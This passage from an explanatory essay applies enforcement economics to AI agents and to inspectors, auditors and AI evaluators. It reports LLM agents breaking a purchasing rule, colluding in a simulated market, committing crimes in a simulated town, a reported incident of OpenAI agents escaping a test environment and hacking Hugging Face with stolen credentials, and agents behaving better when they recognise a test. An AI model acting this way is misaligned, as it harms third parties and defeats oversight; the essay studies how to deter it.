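| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mentioning the small fine sharply reduced compliance in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. Five of the twelve models still complied every time. The other drops are hard to tell from chance because each figure comes from about 25 trials.

Rates fell for more models under the neutral wording. With the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast dropped from 60% to 8%, Kimi K2.5 from 93% to 40% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 71% to 20%. This comparison is less clean, though, because the version without a fine included the sentence "Legal wanted us to be aware", which the versions with a fine left out.

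### A price or plain arithmetic

Okamoto and colleagues interpret the drop as the daycare effect, in which a stated fine turns a prohibition into a cost to weigh. But Becker's model predicts the same drop. The expected fine was a fifth of what breaking the rule saved, so a purchaser who cares only about money should break it on learning how weakly the state enforces it. The instructions without a fine also didn't rule out a penalty. An agent given them may have assumed that the state punishes violations severely, in which case stating the small fine lowered the penalty it expected.

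The loosest wording doesn't settle the matter either. There, the small fine *raised* compliance in ten of the twelve models, and in GPT-OSS-120B it rose from 0% to 74%. On the price interpretation, an optional rule carries no obligation for the fine to displace. On Becker's, a model expects no penalty for ignoring an optional rule, so any fine is bad news. (Complying 74% of the time to avoid an expected loss of $480 is still far more caution than the arithmetic justifies.)

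The researchers also changed the name of the penalty while keeping the sum and the audit risk the same, which should make no difference on Becker's account. With the medium penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied 64% of the time when the instructions called it a "fine", 60% when they called it a "surcharge", 48% for "penalty" and 28% for "charge". These results do not clearly support the price interpretation, because "surcharge" suggests a price but produced more compliance than "penalty".

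Two further conditions would separate the explanations. In the first, the instructions would say that the rule is binding but that breaking it carries no penalty. If the models are weighing expected costs against gains, as Becker describes, they can't comply more often with no penalty than with a small one, but they can if they treat the fine as a price. The second condition would keep the $2,400 fine and the unlikely audit but add that paying the fine doesn't make the purchase lawful. This leaves the expected cost unchanged, so a rise in compliance would suggest that the models had treated the fine as permission. The difference matters to a designer because models that weigh expected costs need a larger expected fine, while models that misread the rule may need only clearer wording.

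In some conditions the models seem not to have done any arithmetic. One set of instructions included a board policy that made cost the top priority and said fines should not override savings when the expected fine was below the extra cost of complying. With a likely fine of $7,200, the expected fine was more than twice that extra cost, so the policy gave no reason to break the rule. Five models complied between 87% and 100% of the time with this fine and neutral wording, but none of the five complied more than 4% of the time once the researchers added the board policy. The models apparently followed the policy's emphasis on cost and ignored its condition. Compliance was also low when there was a deadline and the employee wrote that the certified suppliers were too slow. No model then complied more than 9% of the time under the neutral wording with the small fine.

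These results all come from one purchasing decision, and the twelve models tested did not include the strongest ones of late 2026. Because the fine fell on the company, the experiment measures how much weight a model gives to its owner's costs rather than whether it would act to avoid a loss of its own.

### When agents actually pay

Nobody in the purchasing experiment ever paid a fine, but agents paid fines repeatedly in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms sold the same two products, and a language model ran each firm with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Such firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes, using GPT-5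 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs.

With no rules, 50.0% of runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions lowered this only to 44.4%, and GPT-5 Mini, when it ran both firms, colluded more with the ban than without it. In the third regime, a program monitored output and issued warnings, then fined firms 35%, 75% or 100% of their profit for the round, and suspended them as a last resort. Severe collusion fell to 5.6%. The program imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents seem to have changed course mostly after it intervened, rather than in anticipation of penalties.

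This is the best evidence so far that penalties can work on AI agents, probably because the fines took away what the agents were told to maximise. The evidence has some weaknesses. The enforcement notices also advised firms to diversify across products, which is the opposite of the collusion the researchers were measuring, so an agent could have improved its score just by following that advice. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines added. The monitoring program also used the same measures of concentration and specialisation that defined the outcome. Finally, the researchers were testing their own framework, and they had picked its settings partly because those settings reduced severe collusion in earlier runs.

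Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, got a much less encouraging result from a public-goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from a contribution but the contributor loses. In one version, players can then spend a token to make another player lose three. In human experiments published in 2002 and 2008, this option raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens at all six model sizes Teo tried.

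But the copies also imposed the penalties, and they did it poorly. At three of the six model sizes, they punished high contributors more than low contributors, which would discourage contributing. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, but its final contributions still fell by half a token. This result is a good reason not to let such models police one another, but it is weak evidence about how agents respond to well-aimed penalties, especially since it comes from a single, older model family.

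Agents may also avoid penalties by joining groups that don't impose them. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated. The reasoning models may have been responding to the threat of punishment by avoiding it. If joining is voluntary, a penalty scheme may mostly govern the agents that need it least.

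### Blocking the action beforehand

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared penalties with prevention in a simulated town. The researchers ran four studies and registered the hypotheses and design of each before its main runs. The town had ten agents, all using the same Grok model. They could move around, talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Crime raised an agent's "Influence", which raised its pay.

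In the first study, software that refused the four criminal actions stopped all 87 attempts. Keeping a signed record of every action made no clear difference when no one used the record. The second study added sanctions. Over five runs, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with sanctions based on witness reports, 260 with sanctions based on the signed record, and none when the software blocked crime. Sanctions had little chance to work in this study because victims had to walk to the police station to report anything, and few did.

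The third study let agents report from anywhere. The signed record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%. Over five runs, agents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. It also attacked agents that reported it.

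The sanctions were too small to test whether Anchor could be deterred. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. If every report had been proven, agents would have had to report 38% of crimes for the expected loss to match the gain. Anchor's profile is a good reason to doubt that even this reporting rate would have deterred it.

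There is weak evidence that the other nine agents did respond. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it came from the record. However, the instructions in the second case also included the statement that "a reported crime is always proven", which alone may have caused the difference.

Blocking has its own enforcement problem, because whoever runs the software can cheat. In the fourth study, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the platform. An honest host prevented all crime. When the researchers programmed the host to cheat, it let its own side commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and sanctioned innocent agents on false reports. When every organisation checked each action for itself, the same cheating had no effect. The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host.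 They kept filing complaints that failed and never proposed to expel any of the host's agents. If an action needs the approval of every other organisation, a dishonest organisation could also cheat by refusing lawful actions, but this remains untested.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since all three designed the rule system that blocks actions and two of them designed the protocol behind the shared record. They disclose this, and they published their code and data. The zero-crime results are less informative than they look, because the software could not carry out an action it had refused and the agents had no way to attack the software. The findings on sanctions are largely about Anchor, and they rest on three to five runs per condition with one model family, which the researchers chose because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier project.

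### Deterring, preventing or penalising the owner

In Hurwicz's terms, blocking removes an illegal strategy from the true game, while a penalty leaves the strategy available but lowers its payoff. Where blocking is possible, it is usually the better choice because it works whatever the agent wants. But a program must recognise the forbidden action before it takes effect, and the action must pass through a point that the enforcer controls. A market operator can automatically reject any bid above a set price, but not a bid that is unlawful only because the firm held back supply elsewhere to push the price up. A block must also cover the obvious substitutes. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a limited number of crimes of each kind, the agents in one run used up their intimidations and moved on to punching.

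The enforcer has to penalise someone afterwards when no program can recognise the conduct in advance. Penalising the agent makes sense only if the penalty takes away something the agent is pursuing. The agents in the Cournot market pursued profit, but Anchor apparently wasn't pursuing Influence. Whoever wrote Anchor's profile could probably have prevented most of the crime in the town by rewriting a few lines. This is the main argument for penalising the owner, who picks the model, writes its instructions and decides which tools it gets.

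The fine on the owner must still exceed the owner's gain. If a firm's trading agent breaks the bidding ban, the firm makes $10 million and expects to pay $5 million, so it has no financial reason to correct the agent. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that even a firm that wants to comply can make things worse by copying the penalty schedule into the agent's instructions. For such models, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving out the amounts and stating the rule as a command. An operator could therefore block the banned bids that software can recognise and hold the firm liable for the rest. The operator should rely on the agent's response to fines only if a test supports doing so.

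### A test to run before relying on penalties

The test should use the model that will do the trading, with its real instructions and tools, in a simulation of the market. Suppose a breach earns $10 million, as in the bidding example, and the firm keeps the gain. The tester keeps the wording of the ban the same and changes only the information about penalties, giving probabilities as numbers.

| Information about the penalty | Expected penalty |
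|---|---|
| None | Not stated |
| Breaches carry no penalty | $0 |
| 10% chance of a $50 million fine | $5 million |
| 30% chance of a $50 million fine | $15 million |
| 10% chance of a $150 million fine | $15 million |

An agent that weighs penalties should breach the rule much less often when the expected penalty rises from $5 million to $15 million. If it breaches more often with an expected penalty of $5 million than with none, it is probably treating the fine as a price. A difference in breach rates between the two $15 million conditions would show whether the operator should focus on detection or on a higher cap. If the agent breaches equally often in all five conditions, fines don't affect its behavior, and the operator needs a block unless the agent already obeys the rule when there is no fine.

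The tester should then repeat the conditions with a tight deadline, an order from a manager and a demanding profit target, since models that had otherwise complied broke the rules under this kind of pressure. A longer simulation can show whether agents learn from fines they have paid. For this, the tester should leave a random half of the detected breaches unpunished and compare what the agents do next. Without randomization, comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned agents would mislead, because the worst offenders receive the most sanctions.

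An agent that passes 25 trials without a breach could still have a true breach rate of up to about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a breach. The simulation should look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in the market. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever the firm changes the model or its instructions, because compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models doing the same job.

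## Keeping inspectors and auditors honest

So far we have assumed that whoever detects a breach reports it. But an inspector who catches a firm using the banned bidding practice could take a bribe not to report it, and the firm would pay up to $50 million, the amount of the fine.

### What honesty costs in wages

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal hurts. Let W be the job premium, meaning today's value of everything the job will pay above the inspector's next-best option. Let q be the chance that a bribe comes to light and costs the inspector the job. An inspector who keeps the bribe in either case refuses an offer b only if

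qW ≥ b

With a premium of $2 million and a 0.1 chance of exposure, the inspector accepts any bribe above $200,000. The firm is willing to pay up to 250 times that, so the two should easily agree on a price. If they settle near $200,000, the firm's expected cost of a breach falls from $5 million to $20,000.

At this rate of exposure, an inspector would need a premium of $500 million to refuse a $50 million bribe. The required premium is smaller if an exposed inspector loses the bribe as well as the job, which changes the condition to qW ≥ (1 − q)b. The table shows the largest bribe that an inspector with a $2 million premium would refuse.

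| Chance of exposure | Inspector keeps the bribe | Inspector loses the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.2 million | $0.22 million |
| 0.5 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 0.9 | $1.8 million | $18 million |

Confiscation makes little difference when exposure is rare and a large difference when it is likely.

Raising the fine makes a bribe more tempting for the inspector. If the cap goes up to $100 million, the firm will pay up to $100 million for silence, while the inspector's lowest price is still $200,000. But the higher fine may still deter some breaches. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) sets the bribe at λf, where f is the fine and λ is the enforcer's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. A firm that plans to bribe the inspector then expects to pay pλf. If λ is 0.5, a $50 million fine leads to a $25 million bribe and an expected cost of $2.5 million. A $200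 million fine would raise the expected cost to $10 million, equal to the firm's gain. An inspector who bargains hard therefore helps deter the breach. If the firm can name its own price, λ is close to zero and hardly any fine is high enough to deter it.

High wages are expensive, and they attract applicants who would have done the job for less. Becker and Stigler suggested that recruits instead post a bond, earn interest on it while they serve and get it back when they retire. A $2 million bond gives an inspector as much to lose as a $2 million wage premium, but the operator pays roughly the ordinary wage. The bond also gives inspectors something to lose in the last months of their careers, when little future salary is at stake. However, few would-be inspectors have $2 million, and the bond needs a neutral holder, like a firm's bond. A pension that an inspector loses on dismissal needs no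 cash in advance, but somebody other than the employer should then decide on dismissals.

In the formula, a higher premium achieves nothing if q is zero. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found a similar pattern in a 2003 study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city cracked down on corrupt purchasing in 1996 and 1997. Hospitals' prices for basic supplies fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose somewhat but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown. Compared with the period before the crackdown, higher wages for purchasing staff were associated with lower prices only in the later phase, when audits were moderately intense. At the height of the crackdown, wages made no difference, probably because overpaying was too risky at any salary.

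Ghana doubled its police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribe-taking on the roads. Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang studied more than 2,100 truck journeys, with some 45,000 occasions when an official could have asked for money. Compared with police in neighbouring countries and other officials in Ghana, Ghana's police put more effort into collecting bribes after the pay rise and took larger sums. A low risk of dismissal would explain why higher pay didn't reduce bribes, but not why they grew. Perhaps superiors or relatives who shared in an officer's income began to expect more. The cause is uncertain, but the result is a strong reason not to raise pay without also raising the chance of exposure.

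### Rewards and the extortion they invite

The operator could instead pay inspectors for each breach they report, so that taking a bribe means giving up the reward. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a reward r stops bribery when

r ≥ f − q(F + E)

where F is the fine on a firm caught bribing and E is the enforcer's penalty. If the firm would pay another $50 million and the inspector would lose the $2 million premium, a 0.1 chance of exposure means that the reward has to be at least $44.8 million per case.

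An inspector who can earn $44.8 million by reporting a breach has a strong incentive to invent one. Suppose the operator discovers one false accusation in ten, takes back the reward and dismisses the inspector. Framing an innocent firm is then profitable whenever the reward exceeds about $222,000. The $44.8 million needed to prevent bribery is about 200 times that amount. The inspector may not need to file the false report, because an innocent firm will pay to avoid it. Such payments weaken deterrence in the same way as wrongful fines.

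Polinsky and Shavell show that the best reward for enforcers is either just low enough to prevent framing or just high enough to prevent bribery. In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the best reward is $638. At that reward, enforcers frame nobody, but offenders still pay bribes of $7,546. With weaker enforcers and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery then stops, but innocent people each pay $9,386 when an enforcer threatens to frame them.

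Their most surprising result is that the state shouldn't punish extortion. An enforcer who can no longer extort money from an innocent person will frame that person instead, which is worse for the victim. But punishing extortion may do some good if framing takes effort, or if many enforcers are bluffing when they threaten it.

Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken tested performance pay for property tax collectors in Punjab, Pakistan, in a randomized experiment published in 2016. After two years, areas where collectors received performance pay brought in about 10% more revenue than areas where they didn't. A scheme that rewarded revenue alone raised it by about 14%. But the extra money came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners in the areas with performance pay paid no more tax and reported paying higher bribes. This fits the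 models well, because collectors now gave up more pay by leaving a property undertaxed and so charged more for doing it. Whether the scheme succeeded depends on whether it was meant to raise revenue or reduce corruption.

Rewards also affect how hard inspectors look for violations. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, modelled an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and may take bribes from it. They found that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution. This could happen, for example, if the inspector stops searching for violations once there is no profit in finding them. They still conclude that society should eliminate bribery, because it is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors. According to *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, enforcers paid for each detection may also hold back, because strong deterrence would leave them with fewer offenders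 to catch.

### When the inspector and the firm work together

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper for an article published the following year, Tirole (1985) treats bribery as a problem of coalitions. The model has three tiers: a principal who sets the terms, a supervisor who observes, and an agent who does the work. In Tirole's example, the agent is a worker who makes parts, and the supervisor is an engineer who samples them and reports how many are faulty. If the principal can see every payment among the three, the principal need only pay the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer then has no reason to lie, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the report.

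Hidden payments ruin this arrangement. The worker earns more from a good report and can share the gain with the engineer, who therefore always reports few faults. The principal learns nothing and might as well not employ an engineer. The engineer's reward needn't be cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told managers little about what went on in their shops.

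The article proposes a *collusion-proof* contract, under which the supervisor and the agent can't gain by making a secret deal. The article assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. The principal works out how much the agent would lose if the evidence came out, and pays the supervisor at least that much for producing it. Since the reward has to match the agent's potential loss, the principal also has a reason to reduce that loss by making the agent's pay depend less on what the supervisor finds.

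For the bidding ban, this is a reason not to rely on large fines. A $20 million fine with a detection probability of 0.5 has the same expected value, $10 million, as a $100 million fine with a probability of 0.1. But with the smaller fine, a caught firm would pay an inspector at most $20 million for silence, and the premium needed to keep the inspector honest at q = 0.1 would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. That is still far too high, and the operator would need many more inspections to raise the detection probability to 0.5.

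Whether an operator can use rewards depends largely on whether inspectors can forge evidence. If the evidence is a record of bids that the exchange has signed and the inspector can't alter, a large reward encourages the inspector to hand it over, with little risk that the inspector will frame someone. If the evidence is mainly the inspector's word, the reward encourages the inspector to extort people.

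Tirole also argues that long relationships make secret deals easier, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. An operator could likewise rotate inspectors among firms, though it would lose some expertise.

Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem if they can make deals too. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of guardians who each monitor the next and have no ethical motives. If any two neighbours can bargain away a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Hurwicz's ring of three guards works only if being watched makes a guard honest, and Strulovici's result shows how strong that assumption is. A designer can, however, make bargaining harder. Inspectors can't easily bribe a reviewer if they don't know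 who will review their files. If several inspectors check the same file independently, none of them can sell the firm complete silence, just as the dishonest host in the simulated town lost its power once every organisation checked each action for itself.

### Planted breaches and planted bribes

An inspector who takes no bribes can still fail by not looking. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, a draft of an article published in 2012) gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to check the till against the night's bills. If Ann pays Bob for finding mismatches, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

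In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till now and then. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights, she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he does the work.

Suppose the operator plants a fake forbidden bid in one file out of 20, and checking a file properly costs an inspector $500 worth of effort. An inspector who always writes "clean" without reading misses every planted bid. For reading to be worthwhile, the pay for finding one must be at least $500 ÷ 0.05 = $10,000. An inspector who always writes "breach" is wrong about the other 95% of files, so the pay for correctly clearing a file must be at least $500 ÷ 0.95, or about $526. If the operator plants a bid in one file out of 100, the minimum pay for finding it rises to $50,000. As Rahman acknowledges, the payments grow without limit as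 tests become rarer, and a real employer has a limited budget.

In Rahman's model, the workers being watched follow instructions, so the only breaches are planted ones. A real inspector will also come across breaches that nobody planted. Bob would lose his wage if he reported a waiter for stealing from the till on a night when Ann took nothing. The operator should therefore have somebody else check any breach reported in an unplanted file, and pay the inspector if it is real.

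Covert tests are already common. US airport security staff see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens, and government investigators have tried to smuggle nuclear material across the US border to test the patrols. But a planted breach tests only whether an inspector looks. Rahman concedes that his contract isn't collusion-proof, and a guilty firm can easily show an inspector that its breach is real by offering a bribe.

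The operator can plant bribes as well. Police departments in Oakland and New York tested officers by giving them chances to act corruptly, including dropping wallets of marked money near patrols to see whether the officers handed them in. Suppose nine out of ten bribe offers come from the operator, and an inspector who accepts one of these gets no money and loses the job. The inspector then refuses if 0.9W ≥ 0.1b, so a premium of about $5.6 million is enough to make an inspector turn down $50 million. Without planted offers, the premium had to be $500 million. Genuine offers should be fairly rare, so the operator may not need many fake ones. But the fake offers must be convincing, which might be hard for an offer of $50 million.

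### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Instead of employing inspectors, many regulators require firms to hire private auditors, so an auditor who wants more business has a reason to please the firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit an annual environmental audit.

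Under the existing rules, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently didn't take all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. In the half chosen at random for the new system, the researchers made four changes:

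- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors received between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate reading. Honest audits would presumably have achieved less if the regulator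 had ignored them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two, so it's unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could still secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor. The accuracy bonus avoids the worst problem with rewards, because an auditor gains nothing from exaggerating a plant's pollution.

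Olken's 2007 randomized experiment on corruption in road projects in 608 Indonesian villages supports the emphasis on checking. Officials told some villages in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4%. To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost and compared this with the villages' accounts. The certain audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average. Project officials in the audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some corruption shifted to a form the auditors were less likely to catch.

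### Evaluators of AI developers

AI developers often let outside organisations test their models for dangerous abilities or investigate incidents. A developer that can choose its evaluator, pay it and decide what it may see has at least as much influence over that evaluator as a Gujarati plant had over its auditor.

Access is probably the most important of the three. A pollution auditor can put a probe in a chimney, but an evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. The developer may also decide how long the tests last, whether the evaluator can read the model's internal reasoning or talk to staff, and what the evaluator may publish. Refusing payment from developers therefore removes only part of the conflict of interest, because an evaluator can still lose access by being too critical.

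The Gujarat reforms suggest that a regulator could charge every developer a levy, pay evaluators from the proceeds, assign them at random from an approved list, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. The regulator could also use Rahman's method and give evaluators a model with a hidden fault it knows about, to see whether they find it. The law would need to guarantee evaluators a minimum level of access, because a developer could otherwise leave them with nothing useful to test.

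These reforms would be harder to apply to AI than to chimney emissions. Two competent teams can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so an accuracy bonus could penalise auditors who honestly hold a minority view. Few organisations have the necessary skills, which makes random assignment difficult. Developers also have good reasons to limit who sees their most valuable secrets. Repeat tests and planted faults look easier to introduce than random assignment, because a developer could accept both without admitting many more outsiders.

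### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees feel free to tell them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

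On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three published a letter denying misconduct, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

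OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to the Associated Press account carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

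The researchers describe the events differently. Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without elaborating, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety, and it urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

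Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone for passing on secrets, even to an evaluator it invited in, but it can also use a confidentiality policy as a pretext. METR's detailed report is some evidence that an evaluator can publish serious findings about the developer that chose it. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because staff can't easily tell which conversations are safe.

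*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses a related problem, in which a wrongdoer threatens to retaliate against an informant. If the authority intervenes only after a report, its intervention reveals that somebody has talked. It can protect informants by sometimes intervening without a report, so that an intervention is weaker evidence that somebody has talked. An evaluator could apply the same idea by routinely interviewing randomly selected staff, so that a meeting with the evaluator doesn't mark anyone as a critic. This wouldn't have helped Korbak, whose contact with METR was openly part of his job. Staff in that position need a written rule, agreed with the evaluator before the work begins, on what they may share and who decides whether they have broken it.

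## Checking whether the largest participants can be punished

Even an honest inspector's report has no effect if the enforcer prefers not to act on it. Suppose the market operator adds suspension to the $50 million fine for the banned bidding practice. Suspension would cost the firm $200 million in profits. But the region depends on the firm's power plants, so suspending it would also cost the public $400 million in lost power supply, while preventing only $100 million in losses from future breaches.

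The firm will probably break the rule even though, in theory, the threat of suspension is more than enough to deter it where capped fines are not. The firm would lose $250 million if the operator caught and suspended it, so at a detection probability of 0.1 the expected penalty is $25 million, against a gain of $10 million.

### Reasoning backwards from the last decision

*Backward induction* means starting with the last decision in a game, working out what the player making it will do, and then moving back to the decision before. Here the operator decides last, choosing whether to suspend the firm it has caught. Suspension leaves the public $300 million worse off, so an operator that cares about the public won't impose it. The firm can work this out before it bids, so it expects only the fine, which costs it $5 million on average, and breaks the rule.

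The threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium even if the operator would not carry it out. If the firm believes the threat, it obeys, so the operator never has to act, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. The game theorist Reinhard Selten ruled out such cases in 1965 with *subgame perfection*, a stricter test that a punishment must pass to be credible. It requires each player's strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

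The firm doesn't have to be sure of suspension for the threat to work. If it puts the probability of suspension after detection at s, it obeys when

0.1 × (50 + 200s) ≥ 10

so s only has to be 0.25. An operator with a reputation for stubbornness might manage that. It might even be right to be stubborn, if other firms are watching and letting this one off would lead to more than $300 million of extra breaches elsewhere. Reputation helps much less in a market with one dominant firm, because the operator has few others to impress.

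### Time inconsistency

Governments face the same difficulty even when they want what is best for the public. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) call a policy *consistent* if the government does what is best in each period, taking past decisions as given and expecting to choose the same way later. They show that such a policy usually gives worse results than a plan the government could bind itself to.

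In their two-period case, people make a decision x₁ while expecting a later policy π₂, and then make a second decision x₂. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people choose, and S is social welfare. A government that could commit to π₂ in advance would count this term among its effects:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decision, and the bracket is the value of that decision to society. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so the government leaves the term out. For the market operator, the missing term is deterrence, because suspending the firm can't prevent the breach it has just committed.

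Kydland and Prescott's best-known example is a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government could credibly refuse to protect houses there, nobody would build them. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to build dams and levees, so they build anyway. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that the problem can arise without a conflict of interest between government and citizens or an unforeseen shock.

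The obvious remedy is a law that makes suspension mandatory. Suppose this saves the $100 million whether the firm obeys out of fear or the operator has to suspend it. If z is the probability that the operator suspends the firm, the rule is worth 100 − 400z in millions of dollars, so it does more good than harm only if z is below one in four. A rogue trader or a mistaken finding could trigger the suspension even if the firm's managers want to obey. The rule also needs protection from the legislature, which could repeal it as soon as a blackout begins.

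### Bank rescues

Banks are the most expensive example. If creditors expect the government to rescue a large bank, they lend to it at lower interest rates and worry less about what it does with the money. When the bank is close to failing, the government rescues it because a collapse would hurt depositors, borrowers and other banks. The discount on the bank's borrowing is an implicit subsidy, because the government never voted to pay it.

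Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 2014, the International Monetary Fund put it at up to $70 billion in the United States and up to $300 billion in the euro area for 2011–12. More recent work suggests that it has fallen sharply for American banks. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) found that the largest US banks paid about 170% more for wholesale debt after the 2008 financial crisis than before it, at the same risk of insolvency. Creditors had apparently come to expect much bigger losses if one of these banks failed. European creditors seem less convinced that they would bear such losses. *Systemic at Home* (Deen and Dimitrov, 2026) used the price of insurance against default and found that large European banks still have a funding advantage. Its method attributes to government support any part of the price that ordinary credit risk doesn't explain, so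 the estimate depends on how well it measures that risk.

The American data run from 2001 to 2022, according to the Australian National University, where two of the three researchers work, so they stop just before Credit Suisse nearly failed. On 19 March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in further loans, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion. Taxpayers lost nothing, because UBS gave up the guarantees that August.

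The Swiss regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, and shareholders recovered only a small part of what their shares had once been worth. But depositors and ordinary bondholders lost nothing, so the rescue gave them little reason to be more careful next time. It also left Switzerland with a bigger problem, because UBS's balance sheet is now about twice the country's GDP (Bris, 2026, *Global banks are becoming too large for states to rescue*).

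### Whether to charge HSBC

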